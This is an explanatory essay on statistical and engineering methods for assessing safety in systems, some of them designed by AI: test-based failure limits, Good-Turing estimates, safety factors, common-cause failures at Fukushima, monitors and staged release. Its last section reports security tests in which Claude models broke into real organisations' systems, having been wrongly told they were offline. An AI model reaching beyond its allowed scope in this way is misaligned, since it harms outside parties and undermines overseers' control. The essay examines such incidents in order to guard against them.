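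The argument has an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. Cheap computing widens the exception a little. Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow testing more than ten copies, but a million simulated copies could cover ten billion hours in about 14 months. However, this would measure the failure rate in the simulation, and the model gap would remain.

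### Adding what engineers already know

Engineers need less testing if they have other evidence, such as a proof about a safety subsystem or the record of similar products. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results, but it normally needs a full prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate before testing starts. Few people could justify such a prior, and the estimated risk depends heavily on it when a test produces no failures.

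Conservative Bayesian inference needs less. An assessor might say only, "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than our engineering goal." The method considers every prior distribution consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. Let θ be the assessor's confidence, ε the goal and *p* the rate in the claim. If the test has no failures, the worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of ε and the rest just above *p*, so the confidence after *n* trials is

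$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied this to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. The table shows how much driving is needed to claim, with 95% confidence, that a driverless car is at least that safe.

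| Evidence before road testing | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| None used (rule of three) | 275 million |
| 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver | 69 million |
| 10% confidence in the same goal | 476 million |

Most of the reduction in testing in the middle row comes from the assessor's belief, because the test only has to reduce a 10% doubt to 5%. A car slightly worse than a human driver would have a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, so a clean record roughly halves the doubt. The last row is probably more realistic for an unusual machine-designed system with no service record, and there the method requires more testing than the rule of three. The method also can't support a claim that the car is safer than the goal, however far it drives.

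The method also needs detailed records. A monitor that can override a driverless car fails both when it intervenes needlessly and when it misses a danger. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that logs that don't distinguish between these failures can make a claim dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously.

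### The Good-Turing estimate

The rule of three applies to a test without failures. When tests do reveal hazards, engineers may want to know how likely the next test is to reveal a new type. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised an estimate for questions like this while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. If *f*₁ types have each appeared exactly once in *n* tests, the chance that the next test shows a new type is about

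$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

To see why, suppose each test in turn had come last. It would have revealed a new type only if no other test had shown that type, which is true of exactly *f*₁ of the *n* tests. If 12 hazard types each appeared once in 400,000 test scenarios, the estimate is 12/400,000, or 3 in 100,000. Types that appeared more than once don't affect it. With a count as small as 12, chance alone could easily put the estimate off by half.

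The estimate measures the frequency of new types of hazard but not their severity. Suppose each new type would scratch a bumper and cost $500 to repair. The expected cost is then 1.5 cents per scenario. If each would kill one person, and a regulator values a life at $10 million, the expected cost is $300 per scenario. We can't tell from the 12 hazards already seen which case applies, because the next one may be nothing like them.

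Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose weighting each situation by the harm it could do. That works only for situations people can describe in advance, because nobody can assign a sensible weight to one they haven't imagined.

The answer also depends on what counts as a type. If engineers treat a robot blocking a ramp and a robot blocking a bus stop as the same hazard, they will have fewer types that appeared only once. Pal and colleagues first divided data from wearable movement sensors into 14 activities, then into 78 categories by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in categories with fewer than five examples. They got the same percentage from 275 hospital admissions and took this as a sign that the method is general, but almost any 275 records look sparse when divided finely enough.

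### Results from software and driving

Software testers use the Good-Turing estimate to decide when to stop fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each new behaviour, such as a new path through the code, as a new species, so the tester has something to count even when no bug has appeared. If every new bug comes with a new behaviour, the chance of a new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance of a new bug. This limit fails if the tester counts only paths and the bug is on a path that earlier tests followed without triggering it. Böhme fuzzed six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months and found the estimates reasonably accurate, with smaller errors as the number of inputs grew.

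Later work found that estimates of the remaining risk can be too low or too high. Many fuzzers adapt to each result, so their chance of finding a particular bug rises during the campaign. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this effect adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), they showed that earlier methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) addresses an overestimate. If one test reaches a rare function with 50 blocks of code, a simple count gives 50 blocks seen once, although the test made only one discovery.

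*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how many recordings it takes to capture every category of scenario above a given frequency. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 recordings to be 95% confident of capturing a particular category that makes up one recording in 10,000. Capturing all of 100 such categories with the same confidence takes about 76,000.

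### Attempts to shorten road tests

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, looked for ways to reduce the driving that a safety claim needs. They took their baseline from an example in ISO 21448, an automatic emergency brake that might brake for no reason. The example accepts this if it happens no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If *A* is the accepted rate and α the accepted chance of passing a system that is too dangerous, the brake must cover a distance of

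$$-\frac{\ln \alpha}{A}$$

without braking needlessly. With α = 0.05, this is the rule of three. The standard's example uses only 67% confidence, and raising that to 99% would more than quadruple the distance.

They found ten ways to shorten the test. For each, they assessed whether engineers can calculate how much it shortens the test, what might make the result invalid, what research is missing, and how much engineers must know about the system's internals. Five of the ten show how much the methods vary.

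| Method | Why it saves driving | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Allow for harmless errors | Not every needless stop causes a collision | Engineers know what share do |
| Test redundant channels separately | Each channel can meet a looser target | The channels don't fail together |
| Extrapolate from near misses | Near misses are more common than collisions | The chosen measure of "near" predicts collisions |
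| Drive difficult routes | Failures show up sooner | Engineers can correct for the unusual routes |
| Replay old recordings | New software needs no new drive | The sensors haven't changed |

The required test distance can fall sharply if the assumptions hold. If one needless stop in 100 causes a collision, the accepted rate of needless stops rises a hundredfold and the test distance drops to a hundredth. But Betschinske and colleagues give no overall figure for the reduction. They conclude that every method has gaps or other serious shortcomings, and that nothing they found can fully replace road tests. Continental, which makes driver-assistance systems, funded the work and would gain from shorter tests, so I find this cautious conclusion more convincing.

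They found no published road test that corrected for difficult routes, but the same kind of correction works in simulation. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) made dangerous traffic more common, then gave those runs less weight to compensate. They estimated the accident rate 2 to 20 times faster than with plain random sampling. A 20-fold speedup would reduce 342,000 years to about 17,000.

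Betschinske and colleagues are also wary of prior evidence. They recommend starting with no preference among failure rates until engineers agree on how to include expert knowledge. This is partly because a small software change can greatly alter a system's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues respond to a similar worry by saying that it may be unwise to discard knowledge. Both positions seem reasonable, but for a new kind of design there may be little prior knowledge to discard.

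### When conditions or the system change

All these estimates assume that the tests resemble use. Suppose a system passes 30,000 trials, 30 of them in heavy rain. By the rule of three, its failure rate is at most one in 10,000 across all the trials, but it could be as high as one in ten in heavy rain. If customers use the system in heavy rain a tenth of the time, it could fail once in 100 uses, a hundred times the apparent limit. Covering arrays and accelerated ageing tests don't resemble use either, so the rule doesn't apply to their results.

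Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a car needs when it moves to a new city after driving 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous than the old one, the car needs none. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million more miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor has strong evidence about the car in the old city but only a comparison for the new one. A very long clean record in the old city can even count against the car, because it raises the probability that the old city was unusually easy.

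*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) lets the assessor state a belief about the old and new settings. In its example, a car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the version of the software that the claim covers. If an AI agent rewrites a program every week, each new version starts with almost no test record.

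### Designs chosen because they passed

The rule of three also assumes that engineers choose the design before they see the results. An optimiser does the opposite. Suppose it proposes 100 designs, all of which fail slightly more than once in 1,000 uses, and tests each on its own 3,000 random trials. Each design has about a 5% chance of a clean record, so the chance that at least one has a clean record is

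$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%.$$

The optimiser presents that design, and anyone who sees only the design's record will wrongly conclude that the design meets the limit. People can make the same mistake without a computer. Betschinske and colleagues warn against extending a road test after a disappointing result, because this gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck.

If luck is the only problem, there is a cheap correction. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, engineers divide it among all *N* designs, which changes the limit to

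$$p \approx \frac{3 + \ln N}{n}.$$

For 100 designs this is 7.6/*n*, and for a million it is 16.8/*n*. A million designs therefore require less than six times as many trials each as a single design.

The correction becomes much larger when the search uses each failure to shape the next design, because *N* then has to include every design the search could have reached, not just those it tried. A design with 1,000 yes-or-no choices has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so ln *N* is about 693. After 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 23%, compared with 0.1% for a design chosen in advance. Most searches probably do better than this worst case, but the clean record alone can't show that they did. Selection also affects the Good-Turing estimate, since a search that removes every failure it sees also removes the hazards that appeared only once.

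### What held-out tests restore

Engineers can use the original rule again if they withhold some tests from the designer. They fix the design, draw new trials from the conditions of use, and run them once. They test only one design this way, however many candidates the search tried, so 3,000 trials without a failure again support a limit of one in 1,000 on the failure rate.

Hidden tests give less protection when engineers reuse them. If the designer learns only that a design failed, submits another and stops at the first pass, ten attempts raise the limit on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 5.3/*n*. A detailed report on each failure lets the designer fit the next version to the hidden tests, and this correction no longer applies. For a costly physical test, engineers may have to choose between learning why a part failed and keeping the test valid for the next version.

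New trials also share the flaws of the benchmark or simulator that generates them. The key-value store that regenerated its data would have passed any number of new tests from the same benchmark, because those values would have been predictable too. If a simulation treats a bracket's bolts as perfectly rigid, simulating new loads can't show how real bolts behave.

A different kind of test can reveal such faults. GE's test machine bent some of the brackets that had passed the simulation, and no entrant could have tuned a design to the machine. But GE tested only ten brackets, so even if none had bent, the failure rate among designs chosen in the same way could have been as high as 26% by the exact form of the rule of three.

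## Margins, barriers and revision in service

If ten printed brackets all pass a test, the failure rate could still be one in four, and simulating a million brackets wouldn't test for anything the simulator leaves out. Engineers have long dealt with this kind of ignorance by making parts stronger than the calculation requires, putting a second safeguard behind the first, and monitoring products after selling them. These methods can work even when no one knows which failure will occur, though each relies on its own assumptions.

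### What a safety factor covers

A safety factor is the load that would break a part, divided by the largest load engineers expect it to carry. US aviation rules generally set it at 1.5 for an aircraft's structure. The American pressure-vessel code uses 3.5 in its ordinary design rules, measured against the metal's breaking strength.

Different errors can all draw on this one reserve. If the load is 15% higher than expected, the metal 10% weaker and the wall 5% thinner, the part needs a factor of

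$$\frac{1.15}{0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 1.35,$$

so one with a factor of 1.5 still holds. Nobody had to predict which errors would occur. The reserve also helps with fatigue, even if the brief never mentions it. Where fatigue life falls with the fifth power of stress, lowering the stress by a third makes the part last about 7.6 times as long.

The same factor can go with very different risks, however, because the risk depends on how much loads and strengths vary. If both follow a bell curve, with averages μ and standard deviations σ, the chance of failure depends only on

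$$\beta = \frac{\mu_{\text{strength}}-\mu_{\text{load}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{strength}}^2+\sigma_{\text{load}}^2}}.$$

If strength averages 150 and load averages 100, each with a standard deviation of 10, β is 3.5 and about one part in 5,000 fails. Doubling both standard deviations to 20 lowers β to 1.8, and one part in 26 fails.

Modern building codes set a target for the reliability index β and derive their safety factors from it. The European target for an ordinary building is 3.8 over 50 years, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000. Code writers chose such targets largely by calculating β for existing structures that people considered safe enough. The safety factors therefore depend partly on the service record of familiar designs.

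### Strength that nobody asked for

Older designs also have reserves that no code required. An engineer might calculate that the most heavily stressed part of a frame needs 7.2 mm plate, buy 8 mm because it is a standard size, and use it everywhere. An optimiser set to minimise material thins each region until it only just meets the limit.

Suppose an old frame and an optimised one each have ten struts, and every strut breaks at 150% of its permitted load. In the old frame, one strut carries 100% of its permitted load and the other nine carry 50%. In the optimised frame, all ten carry 100%. Both frames have a safety factor of 1.5. If an unforeseen load adds 60% to one strut at random, the old frame has a one in ten chance of losing a strut, because only the fully loaded one would break, whereas the optimised frame always loses one. The optimised frame is also more vulnerable to weak metal,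 because more of its struts are fully loaded. If a fully loaded strut has a one in 10,000 chance of containing fatally weak metal, the optimised frame has about a one in 1,000 chance of containing at least one such strut.

The search can't remove a margin that the specification requires and the evaluator enforces, so the simplest remedy is to explicitly require the strength that older designs had by accident. The specification could require a higher safety factor, that every strut withstand a modest load from any direction, or that the frame survive the loss of any one strut. British building rules took the last approach after a gas explosion in 1968 brought down one corner of Ronan Point, a London tower block. Designers of tall blocks had to show that the loss of one wall or column, whatever the cause, wouldn't lead to a widespread collapse.

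These requirements add back some of the weight the optimiser was meant to save. More metal doesn't always help, either, because a thicker wall can increase the stress in a part that heats up on one side.

### Two barriers and what they share

Defence in depth means using several barriers against the same harm. If each of two barriers fails once in 1,000 demands (occasions when it is needed), and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands.

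Now suppose a share *c* of each barrier's failures comes from a common cause that disables the other barrier too. With a failure rate of *p* for each, the joint rate is about

$$cp + \bigl((1-c)p\bigr)^2.$$

For *c* = 5%, that is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 5 in 100,000. The common cause accounts for nearly all of it, which determines which improvements are worth buying:

| Arrangement | Joint failures per million demands |
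|---|---|
| Two barriers, fully independent | 1 |
| Two barriers, 5% common cause | 51 |
| A third barrier with the same weakness | 50 |
| Two barriers, each ten times as reliable, still 5% common cause | 5 |
| Two barriers, 1% common cause | 11 |

A third copy of the same barrier adds almost no protection here. Making the barriers different from each other helps much more, if engineers can find out what the barriers have in common.

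For the jet-engine bracket, a second barrier might be a strap that catches the engine if the bracket breaks during a lift. The strap would work whether the bracket broke from fatigue, bad printing or an overload. But if the strap hung from the same bolts as the bracket, it would not protect against a missing bolt. An optimiser that designed both parts for minimum weight might well choose that arrangement, since sharing bolts saves weight, so the specification has to require the two barriers to be independent. Two barriers can also share a flaw if both were approved using the same simulation.

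Where AI runs a system, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding the AI with simpler guards. Some of these guards may also use AI, but the last ones should be conventionally engineered. Safety then requires less trust in the AI that runs the system. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this is hard for a driverless car, because a guard also has to recognise what is on the road, which usually takes machine learning.

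### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators started. The first tsunami wave arrived about 46 minutes after the earthquake. According to the IAEA's *The Great East Japan Earthquake Expert Mission* (2011), the plant's defences could withstand a tsunami of 5.7 metres, and the largest waves were over 14 metres. (The IAEA is the UN's nuclear agency.)

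The water knocked out every power source except one diesel generator, which served reactors 5 and 6. That generator was air-cooled, while most of the others needed seawater pumps for cooling. Reactors 1 to 4 lost their instruments and controls. The fuel in reactors 1, 2 and 3 overheated and melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings.

The plant had three levels of defence: equipment for normal running, equipment to restore a safe state after a disturbance, and safety systems for accidents. The IAEA concluded in its 2015 report that the flood led to common-cause failures at all three. A fourth level, meant to limit a severe accident, needed instruments and power that the flood had already knocked out. Staff used car batteries to open valves and fire engines to pump in seawater. The explosion at reactor 3 then became a common cause of failure for neighbouring reactors,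 because it damaged the hoses and fire engines and disabled the venting route that workers had prepared for reactor 2.

The earthquake also exceeded the plant's design assumptions, but the IAEA found no sign that the shaking had damaged the main safety features. Japanese engineers had built in large margins against earthquakes but nothing comparable against floods. Even a safety factor of 1.5 on the assumed wave height would have given only 8.6 metres. Floods also have what the IAEA calls "cliff edge" effects, because a generator can be safe when the water stops just below it and fail completely when the water rises slightly higher. The flood defences gave almost no warning before they failed, whereas a metal part usually bends first.

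The plant's operator had partly foreseen the tsunami. It had run a trial calculation with a 2002 earthquake model and obtained flood levels similar to those that occurred, but in 2011 it was still evaluating the result and had added no protection. NucNet's *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was Simply Unthinkable Says IAEA Fukushima Report* recounts that Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, blamed a broader assumption that a plant would never lose all power for more than a short time. Someone could have questioned that assumption without predicting the tsunami.

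### Rules for events beyond the design basis

A nuclear plant's design basis is the set of conditions its safety systems must withstand. Japan's 2013 rules strengthened protection against losing every safety function at once and added measures for severe accidents. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2019) followed with a rule based on the lessons of Fukushima.

The American rule, *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires operators to assume that a natural event has removed all alternating-current power and normal access to the water that carries away the reactor's heat. They must then be able to keep the fuel cool and the containment working indefinitely, with outside help. The rule specifies the loss, so operators don't have to list every storm, flood or earthquake that could cause it.

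But the rule requires operators to protect the backup equipment only against natural events no larger than those in the original design basis. A far larger flood could therefore disable both the plant's safeguards and the backup equipment. The NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis* records that the commissioners removed an earlier draft's requirements on re-evaluated hazards.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a wider overhaul, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which would sort events partly by how often they start. Some events that no regulation specifically covers could then be excluded as "non-credible". The NRC aims to focus effort on realistic risks, and it would not change how it treats a total loss of alternating-current power. But Japanese scientists had not considered a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible before one happened, and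 the IAEA warns that historical records are too short to settle such questions. Requirements based on the loss of a function, rather than on its cause, are less vulnerable to this kind of misjudgment.

### Monitors, staged release and stop conditions

A monitor can check an assumption while the product is in use. Krentsel and colleagues recommend one for each important assumption that someone can observe, because the assumption may fail before the product visibly does. Their example is a program that runs well until a driver update reduces its available memory. A check on free memory could give a warning before the program crashed. Each alert needs a response that people chose in advance. For the bracket, a few pairs might be:

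| Assumption | Check in service | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts stay within the four stated loads | Load sensor on the hoist | Remove the bracket and inspect it |
| The bracket stays near 75 °F | Label that changes colour for good when hot | Recalculate its strength at that temperature |
| Vibration does no damage | Vibration sensors on a few engines | Set a fatigue requirement and shorten inspection intervals |

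Staged release limits how many people a hidden fault can reach. For software, Krentsel and colleagues suggest replaying recorded traffic first, then running the new version alongside the old one without affecting users, then releasing it to a small group and finally to everyone. A company could, for example, release a physical product in batches of 100, then 1,000, then 10,000 units, and stop after any batch with a failure.

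| Hidden fault harms | Expected harm, all released at once | Expected harm, in stages |
|---|---|---|
| One unit in 100 | 111 units | 5 units |
| One unit in 1,000 | 11 units | 4 units |

Staged rollout helps most with common faults. Each stage also has to last long enough for the fault to appear, and a month-long stage won't reveal a crack that takes five years to grow. Some faults appear only at full scale. For example, Waymo's taxis overwhelmed its remote staff during the San Francisco power cut, which a handful of taxis would hardly have done.

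A stop condition is a result, chosen in advance, that will halt the release. Stopping at any failure is right when one failure could kill someone, but it can be too strict for minor faults. If poor installation breaks one bracket in 500 whatever the design, a stage of 1,000 sound brackets has an 86% chance of at least one break. A rule to stop at six breaks would halt a sound design less than 2% of the time and catch a design that breaks one bracket in 100 about 93% of the time. Choosing the number beforehand makes it harder for a team under pressure to explain away breaks.

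Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to build confidence as use grows, which they call bootstrapping. The safety target for a type of airliner covers about a billion flight hours, but in the first year a few aircraft might fly only 100,000 hours. If strong evidence suggests that the design has no dangerous fault, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure can support a claim about that first year. The first year's record can then support a claim about the next year, when more aircraft are flying. Without the earlier evidence, 10,000 hours without a failure give only about an even chance that the next 10,000 will also be free of failures.

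### From a cracked bracket to a changed specification

Krentsel and colleagues call for an outer loop around the design loop. When evidence weakens confidence in a product, its team preserves the evidence, identifies and revises what was wrong, reruns the design loop, and releases the result gradually, with stop conditions and a tested way to withdraw it.

Suppose a mechanic finds a crack in one arm of an optimised bracket. The team keeps the bracket, the hoist's load records and the engine's service history. What it changes next depends on what it finds:

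| Finding | Kind of gap | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four stated loads overstressed the arm, but a coarse mesh hid the peak | Evaluation gap | A finer mesh in the check, then a new shape |
| The arm shakes in flight, and nobody required any fatigue life | Requirement gap | A minimum fatigue life and a test for it |
| The printed metal is weaker than the data assumed | Model gap | New material data, then a new search |

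One crack can lead to several changes. If vibration caused it, the simulation needs vibration loads as well as a new requirement.

Thickening the arm may protect this bracket, but if the specification stays the same, the next search for a lighter version will remove the extra metal. The omission may also have shaped other brackets that look different. A company that records which version of the specification produced each part can inspect or recall every part produced from the faulty version, whereas a search by part number would find only the design that cracked.

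Incident reports start this loop only if someone acts on them. Airlines had been reporting corrosion in the Boeing 737's joints for 18 years before the roof of an Aloha Airlines aircraft tore away. Fixes can also accumulate until nobody understands them. Krentsel and colleagues recall the rule-based expert systems of earlier AI, whose rules became contradictory and expensive to maintain. They want each lesson recorded with its evidence, scope, owner and a reason to review it. For example, engineers who double a time limit because one web service is slow should undo the change once the service is fixed.

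### Irreversible harm, blind monitors and missing history

Revision in service begins only after something goes wrong, so it can't prevent a first failure that is irreversible. Krentsel and colleagues partly address this by requiring explicit human approval for irreversible actions and limiting unsupervised agents to actions that people can undo. Staged release also keeps the first loss small when failures are separate, as with stents, although surgeons can't easily remove a stent once it is implanted. Neither measure works for a published weapon design, where one release is enough to cause an irreversible failure, so nearly all the protection has to come before release.

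Monitors that an agent writes from the specification can miss whatever the specification omits. If the specification never mentions vibration, for example, the agent is unlikely to include a vibration sensor. Krentsel and colleagues therefore want people to review the monitors and add independent measurements.

A detector for unfamiliar situations can still miss some of them. The National Academies explain that a neural network learns only the distinctions its training required, so something new can look familiar if it differs in a way that never varied in the training data. Engineers can test the detector on kinds of novelty they already know about, but they can't check before release whether future kinds will resemble those.

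Monitors that watch for physical effects depend less on designers imagining each failure in advance. The software in the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 failed to recognise that she was underneath, but the car detected a slipping wheel and stopped, which limited the harm. Complaints, repair bills and results that look too good can also reveal problems that no sensor was designed to detect. People have to review this evidence, though, and Krentsel and colleagues warn that operators who see only rare, difficult cases can lose the practice they need to handle them.

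The lack of service history is hardest to make up for when a part has an unusual shape. A safety factor of 1.5 may be ample for a familiar kind of machined bracket but too small for a thin, branching one that fails in a new way. A company can start with a larger factor, which makes the part heavier, and lower it as inspections and service records accumulate. Bootstrapping can also help, but Bloomfield and Rushby caution that systems containing AI may not qualify, because bootstrapping relies on a near-complete understanding of how the critical parts work. A bracket designed by AI is more likely to qualify than a neural network, since engineers can cut it open and calculate its stresses. However, a company that lets an agent revise the shape every week may never build up enough service history on one design to lower the factor.

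### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

There is little published evidence that monitoring caught an unforeseen failure in these years. The closest case is Anthropic's review of its security tests, which found three runs in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models had been wrongly told in their instructions that they had no internet access, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

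The review found a failure that the test designers hadn't allowed for, and it led to specific repairs. Krentsel and colleagues list a check that the test environment is isolated, a requirement to stop and ask when the surroundings contradict the instructions, and a monitor for violated assumptions. But the review came after the break-ins, so it is evidence for incident review and not for live monitoring. A much simpler monitor could have helped earlier, such as a script that tried to reach an outside website before each run and cancelled the test if it succeeded.
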